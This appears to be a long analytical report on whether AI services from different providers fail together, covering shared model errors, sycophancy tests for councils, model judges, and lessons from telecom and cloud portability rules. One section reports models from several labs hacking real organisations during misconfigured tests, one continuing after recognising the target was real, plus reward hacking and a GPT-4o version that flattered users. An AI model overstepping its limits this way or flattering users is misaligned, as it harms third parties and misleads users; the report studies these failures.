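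In the text experiments, researchers adapted a language model called RoBERTa to four tasks and compared failures by gender, because the tasks had no individuals in common. Leaving the model unchanged and training a small classifier on top produced the most joint failures. Retraining all the weights produced fewer, but so did a method that left 99.92% of them unchanged, so the proportion of weights that two services share is a poor guide to how alike their failures will be. Most deployers today leave the weights unchanged and adapt a model through instructions and retrieved text. That looks most like the classifier method, but the comparison is loose because RoBERTa was far smaller than today's models and did not follow instructions.

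In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems using records from 2020 to 2022. They compared three competing systems on each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, facial emotions and the sentiment of a text. On one collection of spoken digits, the systems got 22%, 26% and 47% of recordings wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 2.7% of recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9%. In all 11 collections, the three systems failed together more often than they would have by chance.

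Improvements did little for the people whom every system failed. When one system improved, on average only 10% of the gain came from cases that both its rivals also got wrong, although those cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. In one example, an Amazon system corrected 78 such cases and introduced 78 new ones.

Toups and colleagues could not test whether the systems shared training data or other components because the companies disclosed so little. Some of the overlap probably arose because certain cases were harder than others, but difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. The systems also came from different companies, so a shared provider can't fully explain joint failures.

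In their medical data, two AI models and two dermatologists judged 656 images of skin lesions. On images that both dermatologists judged correctly, the models failed together about as often as expected by chance. On images that both dermatologists got wrong, the models' results were more alike than chance would predict. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did. Human reviewers may therefore be least useful on the cases where models tend to fail together, although two doctors and two older models are a small basis for a general rule.

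### What a deployer can do without leaving

The simplest precaution is to use a fixed version of a model and decide when to replace it. A council that waited two weeks before adopting any update would never have run the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI had withdrawn it by then, after ChatGPT's users complained.

Fixed versions keep any fault they already contain, and the provider may still change the filters around them. Providers also retire them. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3. Those dates didn't apply to the programming interface, but similar notice there would be short for a public body whose security review takes six months. A retirement can also undo staggered updates, because agencies that had put off an update for different lengths of time must all move by the same date, and many will move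 to the same replacement.

Agencies can reduce that risk by staging their updates. Suppose two of the 20 agencies adopt each new version first, and the others follow only if those two find no fault. A faulty version causes a squared harm of 400 if all 20 agencies run it and 4 if only two do. If the first two have an 80% chance of finding the fault before the others update, the expected squared harm is about 84 (4 from the trial, plus a 20% chance of 400). If they have no chance of finding it, staging only delays the harm.

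OpenAI had tried the update on a small group first, and the group liked it. Either of the two agencies could make the same mistake if it judged a new version by how satisfied people were with its answers. It would do better to compare a sample of answers with the official rules, ideally in a service where a caseworker sees each answer before the public does.

A council can run its own tests for sycophancy. Staff could write each question in two ways, one neutral and one that makes clear what the person hopes to hear, such as "Does this job affect my carer's payment?" and "I really need this job, so please tell me I can keep my payment." The correct answer is the same, so a model that makes more mistakes on the hopeful version is telling users what they want to hear. If a new version of the model gives a flattering wrong answer to 2% of the hopeful questions, a test with 100 of them has an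 87% chance of catching at least one error, compared with 45% for a test with 30.

The council should repeat these tests every few weeks on the live service, because a new filter or default setting can change the answers while the version name stays the same. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model within a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Regular tests would give the council a similar warning of mistakes that matter to carers, which a provider's general monitoring is unlikely to count.

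## Do different providers fail independently?

If the council's tests show that its assistant flatters carers, switching to another provider's model will help only if the new model lacks the same tendency. Toups and colleagues compared commercial systems from different companies and found that they often failed on the same cases. Those systems dated from 2020 to 2022 and did narrow jobs such as recognising spoken digits, but more recent comparisons cover hundreds of language models.

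### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They looked only at these questions because two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. Their data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by giving them all the same questions. The leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

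Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time on average. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but pairs still agreed 42.3% of the time on average. Nearly every pair on both leaderboards agreed more often than chance. In the oddest case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

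The 60% is roughly the share of joint errors that a comparison of the two models would miss, not the chance that a second model fails when the first one does. Suppose a council sends 1,000 questions to models from two providers, and both get the same 20 wrong. At the Helm rate, they give the same wrong answer to 12 of those 20, so staff who investigate only the disagreements will miss these and find the other eight. The rate might be lower for questions about a carer's payment, because an answer can be wrong in more than three ways. The extra options seem to have lowered it on the Hugging Face questions.

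Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves, because some wrong answers are nearly right or more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Their third dataset is closer to a real decision. Twenty models scored 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, or 1,800 pairs. The researchers scored 450 pairs by hand and checked whether different models departed from the human score in the same way. The correlation between two models from different companies was typically about 0.65. Part of that is probably an artefact, because an unusually harsh human score would make every model seem too generous.

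Kim and colleagues also used these scores to simulate 20 firms that advertise the same job and each interview the top quarter of applicants. If all 20 used one model, they would interview the same people and turn away the other 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% isn't a failure rate. But the gap between 75% and 20% suggests that using different models can spread opportunities much more widely, even when the models' errors are far from independent.

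### Shared company or shared accuracy

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to examine which pairs of models agree most. The regression estimates how much agreement changes with one feature of a pair while holding the other measured features fixed.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Both models from the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
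| Both built on the same architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On Helm, accuracy matters about six times as much as a shared company in predicting whether two models give the same wrong answers. On Hugging Face, a shared company matters slightly more than accuracy, and a shared architecture matters more than either. The results probably differ because Hugging Face ranks open models, many of them adapted from the same base model, so two entries can have very similar weights. Helm includes the proprietary models that a council would be more likely to buy. For those, the regression suggests that two accurate models from different companies will share more wrong answers than two mediocre models from the same company.

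The measure that Kim and colleagues used ignores every question that at least one model got right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed one that uses all the questions. It is the agreement between two models beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

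If two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions and their answers are otherwise independent, they will both be right on 81% and will choose the same wrong answer on another 0.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, their score is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Without this correction for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, any two accurate models would look alike. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which an older measure did not. It also accounts for each model's confidence in its answer.

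Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. Goel and colleagues doubt that much of this trend arises because better models have only hard or badly written questions left to miss, since similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions, which are the kind that deployers use.

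Both papers date from 2025, and providers have released much stronger models since, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued. Nogueira and colleagues' study of AI-written programs, discussed earlier, found the opposite pattern in code. Weaker models failed on similar inputs, while stronger ones failed in more distinct ways. The most similar pair of models, Claude 3.0 Haiku and DeepSeek Coder v2, had three times the similarity score of the least similar pair. Programs written by the same model still tended to fail together, so changing models did make failures somewhat more independent in this study.

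### When one model checks another

GOV.UK Chat uses a language model to check answers before users see them. A council that copies the design might use another provider's model for this check, so that the assistant's model doesn't check its own answers.

Kim and colleagues used each model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same one. It tended to overrate models from its own provider the most. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it gave no credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

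Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

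A checker from another provider should therefore be better than one from the same provider, but it is still not an independent reviewer. To measure how far it is from independent, Ghanem proposes that staff compare how often it misses the assistant's own errors with how often it misses errors from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 between the two rates would indicate independence. If the checker misses 30% of the assistant's errors but only 10% of errors that staff planted, the ratio is 3.

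Ghanem also lists what two AI systems can have in common, including training data, a common ancestor model, training methods and the surrounding software. A different company's model will have different training methods and perhaps a different ancestor, but usually much of the same training data. Ordinary software with fixed rules shares none of this. A calculator that applies the earnings limit would catch the wrong answer about the carer's part-time job whichever company's model had written it, but it wouldn't help with questions that nobody had written a rule for.

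### A floor that more models cannot lower

If two providers' models share some errors, adding a third and fourth provider might still help. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much more providers help, using models that traded in a simulated financial market.

The researchers gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, each with a price, an estimate of the asset's true value and other information such as recent trends and analysts' views. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value, so the researchers first removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between the price and the estimated value. They then measured how strongly the remaining parts correlated within each of the 21 pairs of models.

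If each model's remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the average over N models has variance

σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

The first term shrinks as the number of models, N, grows, while the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Averaging two models would lower the variance to about 0.0155, and averaging three would lower it to about 0.0137. A second model therefore achieves half of the reduction possible from adding models, and a third raises that to two-thirds.

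A correlation of 0.48 is close to the earlier case in which half of each provider's risk came from a common cause. In that case, dividing 20 agencies among three providers cut the expected squared harm from 4.0 to 2.7, compared with 1.4 if the providers failed independently. The comparison is loose because a trade that the price gap doesn't explain may be a reasonable response to a trend or a shortage of cash rather than a mistake.

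The more capable the two models in a pair, the more their remainders correlated. Whether they had the same provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main source of correlated failure, but their evidence on providers is limited. Their list has two models from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. A fairly large provider effect could go undetected in such a small sample. With 2,485 pairs on Helm, Kim and colleagues did find a small effect.

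Ross and colleagues went on to simulate whole markets in which every AI trader used the same model. With accurate information, the AI traders kept the price closer to the true value than traders who bought and sold at random did. The researchers then showed every AI trader the same commentary, which wrongly claimed that the official estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did with random traders alone. The simulated market is much simpler than a real one, but the council's outdated web page raises the same problem. If 20 agencies retrieve the same misleading guidance, they may all give the same wrong advice even if they use different models.

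### Do providers share tendencies as well as mistakes?

Wrong exam answers are usually mistakes, whereas alignment failures come from a model's tendencies. Two models could make many of the same mistakes about chemistry even if only one of them flattered its users, or they could both flatter their users but make different mistakes about chemistry.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three overestimated how likely the events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests that the models inherited such biases from people through their training data.

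He also reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, and describes the three as "a single oracle with noise". But even unrelated forecasts can have highly correlated errors, because each error is a forecast minus an outcome, and the outcome is the same for all the models. For example, if two forecasters chose their probabilities independently of the question and each other, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. The models' shared lean towards yes is better evidence of a common tendency, although ordinary uncertainty would produce some of that lean if most answers in the question set were no.

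### Four companies, one contractor

Between July and September 2026, it emerged that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all broken into the systems of real organisations, mostly during tests of the models' hacking ability. These incidents are a more direct test of whether providers fail independently, though a messier one.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models for AI companies, in which a Claude model had to retrieve hidden information from a made-up target. The model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and in three incidents the model attacked real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in a test by the same firm.

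Irregular also tested the other companies' models. OpenAI reported that its models had reached the public internet through a misconfigured Irregular test. In August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) named Meta as another affected company. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reported that these models had also been in an Irregular test. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Google had been one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

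At least part of the common cause was a contractor. Four rival companies had trained their models separately but relied on the same firm to isolate some of their tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe an exercise whose made-up target had the same name as a real web address, so their models may have faced the same exercise. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

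The test design probably contributed too. In Anthropic's cases, the model had instructions to break in somewhere, with no limits on where it could look. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

An open connection and a careless instruction don't explain why a model would continue after signs that its target was real. Anthropic's three models responded differently to those signs. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target as a real company in its written reasoning and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then concluded that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's later reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

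In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But in September, after a longer investigation, it attributed them partly to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. In a simulation of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer Claude models did so in roughly 30%, so for this fault, newer models from the same provider were a considerable improvement.

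Irregular's misconfiguration did not cause two other incidents. In the incident that prompted Anthropic's search, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the other, after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave it internet access. These incidents make it more plausible that models from at least two developers have a similar tendency to take unauthorised actions in pursuit of a task.

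It is much harder to say how strongly that readiness correlates across providers, because the public cases are the ones in which a model got in. To estimate a correlation, researchers would need to know how often each company's models had the same opportunity and did not take it. The incidents do show that customers of different AI companies can share a cause of failure that would not appear in a list of providers. A council and a hospital that use different models but hire the same firm to install them are in a similar position.

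### Why training might push providers the same way

Developers use broadly similar methods, so they may produce similar faults without copying one another. Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause, because the score it rewards never exactly matches what the developer wants. One version of GPT-4o flattered users partly because its training rewarded their approval, and another company that rewarded approval in the same way could get the same result.

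Ross and colleagues suggest that training models to give the answers people prefer may push capable models from different companies towards the same behaviour. Spiro suggests that such training may have led his three models to similar standards of helpfulness. Both offer this as only one possible explanation, and neither tested it. Goel and colleagues found that the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with it.

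Developers may also have the same trouble removing such faults. Anthropic reports that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted, becomes harder to reduce as models advance. If other companies have the same difficulty, their most capable models could all keep some tendency to reward hack.

That would be a serious common cause, but it is still a conjecture, and Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents offers mixed evidence for it. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some training records, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour seemed to reduce the problem. Companies make different choices about such exercises, so even if they face the same pressure, it may not affect their models equally.

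### Differences between models, found or made

An agency that wants its providers to fail independently could look for models that differ in ways that make shared failures less likely. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to find such pairs without access to the models' weights or training data. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through file-compression software. Two texts that share patterns compress better together than two that don't. They then corrected for the mix of characters in each text to measure how differently any two models write.

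Tieman and Markou then gave the models ten sets of unrelated test questions. The chance-corrected rate of shared wrong answers was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and about half that, 0.086, among the pairs that wrote least alike. There was almost no such pattern when pairs were compared on a more obvious measure, how far the meanings of their answers differed. The link between writing style and shared errors is too weak to predict much about any one pair, and even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou also haven't tested whether a service would fail less often if it chose models that write differently. Still, the choice of second model seems to matter, and whether it comes from a different company is a poor guide to that choice.

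Developers could also make models differ on purpose. As described earlier, Cohen and colleagues showed that retraining on the same data can remove errors caused by chance in training but not errors caused by gaps in the data. To keep models from sharing the second kind of error, they consider training each model on a separate sample. If a model trained on one sample has a 20% chance of misjudging a particular person, the chance that three models trained on separate samples all misjudge her is 0.8%.

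Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a developer needs more data to make a joint failure much rarer, however it trains the models. In their example of a small group that may be missing from the sample, cutting the chance of a joint failure from 1% to 0.01% takes about twice as much data. Providers that already train on most of the public internet can't easily double their data. The theory also concerns models that sort cases into two classes, which are far simpler than a benefits assistant. For language models, Goel and colleagues say it is an open problem how to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, and their early results suggest that a different architecture may not be enough.

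### What a second provider buys

Switching to a second provider protects a service best when the cause of the failure lies inside one company. The order that removed Claude Fable 5 left other companies' models running, and the update that made GPT-4o flatter users resulted from OpenAI's own choices about training and testing. An agency with a tested alternative from another company could have kept its service running in the first case and switched away from the faulty model in the second. This protection fails if both models run on the same host and the host goes down, or if a legal order covers both companies.

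The same agency gains almost nothing when the cause of an error lies outside the models, such as an outdated page of guidance or a contractor's mistake. When errors come from shared training data, the evidence suggests a partial benefit. Ross and colleagues' estimate implies roughly half the benefit the agency would get if the models failed independently, but that estimate comes from seven models in a simulated market and could be well off for a benefits office.

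Shared tendencies such as sycophancy are the least certain case, because none of these studies measures how often different providers' models have the same one. An agency that has found such a fault has a better chance of escaping it than the average correlation suggests, because it needs only one model without the fault. Suppose each of three rival models has a 60% chance of flattering users in the same way. If those chances were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one model did not. They probably aren't independent, so the true chance is lower, but the council can check whether any of the three lacks the fault by putting its 100 hopeful questions to them before it moves.

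A second provider helps against an unnoticed fault only if the council is already comparing the two models' answers and those answers differ.

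## Portability and interoperability: what telecoms and platform rules achieved

The switching costs described earlier could delay a council's move to a better model by months. Regulators have spent decades lowering such costs in telephony and, more recently, in online platforms and cloud computing. Their results are the closest thing to a test of premise 5, that easier switching would reduce correlated failure.

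Four kinds of rule matter here, and each removes a different obstacle:

| Remedy | What the customer can do | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Number portability | Keep an identifier, such as a phone number | The cost of telling everyone about a new one |
| Data portability | Take a copy of their data to another provider | The cost of rebuilding records or losing them |
| Interconnection or interoperability | Reach people on another network without joining it | The network effect that favours the largest network |
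| Limits on exit fees and contract terms | Leave without a penalty or a long wait | Costs that the provider itself imposes |

A network effect makes a service more valuable to each user as more people join. It differs from a switching cost because it also influences people choosing their first provider. Someone buying a first phone may pick the network most of their friends use if calls within it are cheaper, and number portability wouldn't change that choice because they have no number to lose.

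### How a number moves between networks

Phone numbers used to tie customers to a company because the digits showed which company should carry the call. From 1986, each US long-distance company had its own three-digit codes for toll-free numbers, which came straight after the 800. A mail-order firm that changed company had to change its number, and reprint every catalogue that carried it. That ended on 1 May 1993, when local telephone companies began using a system that could send any toll-free number to any long-distance company, as Viard explains in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*

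Mobile networks later did much the same. According to the guide *Mobile Number Portability in Hong Kong*, a customer there applied to the new operator, which passed the details to the old one for verification. The customer could then use the same number on the new network. Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu report in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (2025) that the US introduced mobile portability in November 2003, with a central database coordinating moves that normally took two or three hours each. No company could offer number portability alone, because the company losing the customer also had to take part.

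### Prices and switching

Viard's study of toll-free numbers is unusually convincing because it has a comparison group. He examined 219 AT&T contracts with large businesses, filed between 1990 and 1994. Some included toll-free calls, while others covered only services that had always been portable. Portability lowered the average price of calls by 4.4% across all the contracts but had no significant effect on those without toll-free calls. Toll-free calls made up 31% of the average contract, so Viard estimates that their price fell by about 14%.

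AT&T cut prices most for its largest customers, who were probably the most locked in. Its prices on contracts with toll-free calls fell by 7.8% in total, including 3.4 percentage points after the government had decided on portability but before customers could move their numbers.

The regulator had also ruled that customers could cancel any contract of this type that was active when portability began, and AT&T renegotiated many contracts before customers could cancel them. Some of the price fall may therefore reflect the freedom to leave a contract. Similarly, a 2012 reform in Chile introduced number portability and removed contract restrictions at the same time. Average prices fell by 7.2%, according to *Switching Costs and Introductory Pricing in the Wireless Service Industry*, but this figure doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

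The effect of mobile number portability seems to depend on how quickly numbers are transferred. *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (Lyons, 2006) compared up to 38 countries, with and without portability, between 1999 and 2004. Where the rules required a transfer within five days, average revenue per minute fell by 6.6% at first and 12% in the long run. Churn, the rate at which customers leave a network, rose by about 14% at first and eventually 35%. Countries that allowed more time had no significant change in either.

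The difference in effect between fast and slow countries is statistically significant for churn but not for prices. Lyons calls the five-day threshold essentially arbitrary. Regulators in countries with fast transfers may also have been more determined in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

British experience also suggests that slow transfers discourage people from keeping their numbers. Forecasts made before portability put its net benefit to the UK economy at £98 million, according to *Mobile Number Portability* (2003). But transfers initially took 25 days on average, and only 12% of residential customers who changed network kept their number, far fewer than forecasters had expected. After the average fell to five days, the share rose to about 18% among residential customers and from about half to 80% among businesses, which have more to lose from a new number. Lyons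 took these figures from a study for the UK's Office of Fair Trading.

Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2016), in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, found that portability lowered mobile prices by at least 4.15% in 15 EU countries between 1999 and 2006. The paper estimates that consumers gained €2.15 or more per person per quarter. An earlier draft put the price fall at 7.9%, according to the blog post *Switching Costs and Competition* (2013), so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

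The US estimate is similarly sensitive. Chen and colleagues found that advertised mobile prices fell by 5.4% after portability, but by only 2.1% when they left out the first two months and the last month of their data. Every US market adopted portability at the same time, so they had no unaffected market for comparison. *The economic impact of wireless number portability* found that prices after the same reform fell least for customers on the smallest plans, by about 1%, compared with nearly 7% for those on plans with the most minutes.

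By contrast, a more recent study, *Out of the Trap* (Abolfathi, Fosfuri and Santamaria, 2022), found that mobile operators' revenue per user rose by 16% after portability, and that their profits rose too. It followed operators worldwide from 2000 to 2017 and compared those in countries that had adopted portability with those in countries that had not yet done so.

Their explanation is that lock-in had made companies compete harder for new customers. Operators would sell cheap prepaid plans at little profit because they expected some customers to move up to their expensive contracts later. Once customers could take their number to another company when they upgraded, the cheap plans were no longer worth subsidising. Prepaid revenue per user rose by 16%, while contract revenue per user barely changed. Farrell and Klemperer's account of bargains followed by higher prices, mentioned earlier, has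 the same logic. If AI providers offer governments cheap assistants because they expect to keep those governments as customers, a portability rule could end the low prices.

These results may conflict less with Lyons's than they seem to, because revenue per user can rise while revenue per minute falls. Someone who pays 16% more and talks 25% more pays about 7% less per minute. Abolfathi and colleagues found no increase in minutes on prepaid plans, but they found that customers moved to contracts, where people may call more. Studies most often find that prices fall by a few per cent, but a fall isn't guaranteed.

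### Did the largest networks shrink?

*Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* (Shi, Chiang and Rhee, 2006) found that prices fell as expected after Hong Kong introduced portability in March 1999. It also found that the policy, which was meant to help small companies grow, may have made the market concentrate faster, because calls within a network commonly cost less than calls to other networks.

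Suppose two networks have 60% and 40% of customers, and both charge 10 cents a minute for calls within the network and 30 cents for calls to the other one. Someone who makes 100 minutes of calls a month, spread evenly over all customers, pays $18 on the large network and $22 on the small one. Before portability, a customer of the small network might pay the extra $4 to keep her number. With portability, she can switch to the large network and keep it. If enough people switch to raise the large network's share to 70%, the monthly difference doubles to $8, and more people have a reason to leave the small network.

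Number portability removed a switching cost but left a network effect in place. Calls within a network were cheaper than calls to other networks, so customers of the large network could call more people at the lower price. A rule on interconnection prices could have removed this advantage by making both kinds of call cost the same.

Portability can lower prices even if few people switch, because a large operator can keep customers by offering them its rivals' prices. Hutchison, which claimed 34% of the Hong Kong market, let some customers choose any rival's price plan without leaving, according to RCR Wireless' *MNP CARRIER-SWITCHING LESS THAN EXPECTED*.

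In the US, customers moved towards better service. Among the national carriers in 2003, Verizon had the highest satisfaction rating and AT&T the lowest. They cut prices by almost the same amount, 5.6% and 5.7%, yet Verizon's average share across 25 cities rose by 1.3 percentage points while AT&T's fell by 4.2 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that many people had put up with AT&T's poorer service to keep their numbers.

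Whether this raised concentration depended on which carrier had been leading. In Pittsburgh, Verizon's share of customers rose from 53.5% to 57%. In San Francisco, the share of AT&T, the previous leader, fell from 36.3% to 22.2%, while Verizon hardly gained. The largest carrier's share was higher after portability in 15 of the 25 cities and lower in the other 10. These shares come from a household survey with only several hundred respondents in many cities, so changes of a point or two could be noise.

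Wei and Zhu (2018), in *The Asymmetric Impact of Customer Information Portability on Service Competition*, studied 218 operators in 52 countries and found that small companies gained market share from large ones. But large companies kept the more valuable contract customers and tended to remain dominant, while small ones attracted people on cheaper pay-as-you-go plans. An earlier version of the paper, *Pro-Competition Public Policy in Network Markets with Switching Costs*, found that small companies gained most in markets that were growing fast and were initially less concentrated. Abolfathi and colleagues found no significant change in concentration.

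| Study | Where | Effect on market shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Hong Kong | Large networks may gain |
| Chen and colleagues | 25 US cities | Customers move to better networks; the top share rises in 15 cities |
| Wei and Zhu | 52 countries | Small companies gain, but large ones stay dominant |
| Abolfathi and colleagues | Worldwide | No significant change in concentration |

The evidence doesn't support the claim that easier switching generally spreads customers across providers. The Hong Kong mechanism probably matters less for AI models, because a council pays no extra to exchange letters with a council that uses a different model. The American mechanism seems more relevant, because if most public bodies agree on which model is best, easier switching will help them all move to it.

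### Data and messages

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right to obtain the personal data they have provided to an organisation in a common machine-readable format, and to have it sent directly to another organisation where technically feasible. This right to data portability covers data that the organisation processes by automated means, based on the person's consent or a contract with them. It doesn't cover data that a public authority needs for its official tasks.

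A copy of someone's data is often less useful for switching providers than a phone number they can keep. A music service might export a list of songs that a rival can't match to its own catalogue, and the GDPR doesn't oblige the rival to accept the file. A social network can hand over someone's photographs, but their friends will still be on the old network. Reliable figures on how often people use the GDPR's right to data portability are hard to find, so its effect on switching is largely unknown.

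The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Meta to let rival messaging apps connect to WhatsApp free of charge, so that people can message friends on WhatsApp without joining it. The rival apps must serve users in the EU, use end-to-end encryption and complete Meta's approval process.

Take-up has been very low. The law's obligations have applied since March 2024, but by December 2026 Meta had named only two partner apps, Haiket and Balsio, formerly BirdyChat (Stan, 2026, *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*). Neither is a major rival. Group chats had only just become available, and only with Balsio.

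One obstacle is that WhatsApp users must turn the feature on. If half of them did so independently, a Balsio user could write to half of her WhatsApp contacts. But she could start a group with four of them only if all four had opted in, which would happen about 6% of the time. Friends can ask each other to change the setting, but they could also ask the Balsio user to install WhatsApp, which is free. Many people already keep several messaging apps on one phone, and this multi-homing gives them most of what the law is meant to provide.

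### The cloud-switching rules

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is the closest fit for a public body buying computing services. It requires cloud companies to support data portability and limits their fees and contract terms. A contract can require at most two months' notice of a switch. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete it, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. A customer could therefore wait about three months in total, or nine if the provider needs the full extension.

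From 12 January 2027, cloud companies will not be allowed to charge customers for switching, including for transferring their data out (Nordqvist, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, 2026). Until then, they can recover costs directly linked to the switch. The ban applies whether the customer moves to another provider or to its own computers.

The ban doesn't cover the customer's own work. The council in the earlier example would pay £150,000 to change models and save £60,000 a year. If £10,000 of that cost were exit fees of this kind, banning them would let the council recover its costs in 28 months instead of 30.

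The law makes leaving a provider free, but providers can still charge for transferring data when a customer uses two clouds in parallel. This matters for resilience because a service that keeps a second provider running can recover from an outage much faster than one that has to move first.

Some details were still unsettled in late 2026. The Dutch competition regulator had published 52 pages of draft guidance with a 28-question checklist for contracts, and companies could comment on the draft until 6 November (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* includes standard clauses for cloud contracts, but companies don't have to adopt them.

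The Data Act may also change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the Data Act and other laws to cut businesses' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). In late September 2026, Supramundane Agency was still advising negotiators on which of the package's data provisions to keep (*A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, 2026). It is too early to judge whether the switching rules work, because the main ban on charges has not yet taken effect.

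### Why phone numbers were easier

Number portability had several advantages that the later rules lack. A phone number is a short string of digits that works the same way on every network, so the customer didn't have to convert or test it, and the new company knew how to use it. A cloud customer, by contrast, may need to move databases, access controls and software that depends on one company's tools.

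The services were also close substitutes. A toll-free call carried by MCI, AT&T's main rival in that market, did the same job as one carried by AT&T. Differences in quality and billing gave customers reasons to switch, but they didn't have to learn a new way to make calls. The Data Act has different rules for services that are easy to substitute and those that are not. For basic computing and storage, the old provider must take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results from the new one. For more complex cloud services, it mainly has to provide open interfaces and export the data.

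A regulator also had to require portability. The technology for toll-free portability existed in 1987, but a court had ruled that it belonged to AT&T, and that ruling delayed portability by six years. AT&T had little reason to hurry, since the old arrangement helped it keep customers. Lyons's results suggest that regulators also need to set a short deadline for completing a switch, because a right to switch may change very little if switching takes weeks.

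An enforcer and a deadline were not enough to make messaging interoperability work. The European Commission has shown that it will act quickly against Meta. In June 2026, it gave the company five working days to restore rival AI chatbots' access to WhatsApp, according to Stan. But messaging interoperability also depends on rival companies choosing to connect their apps and on users turning the feature on, and no order to Meta can compel either. Number portability depended only on the customer wanting to switch.

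These conditions come from comparing a few reforms that differed in many ways, so it is hard to know which conditions mattered most. Wei and Zhu found that contracts became even more important after number portability, which suggests another condition, that companies can't replace the old obstacle with a new one.

### Leaving a network without escaping its faults

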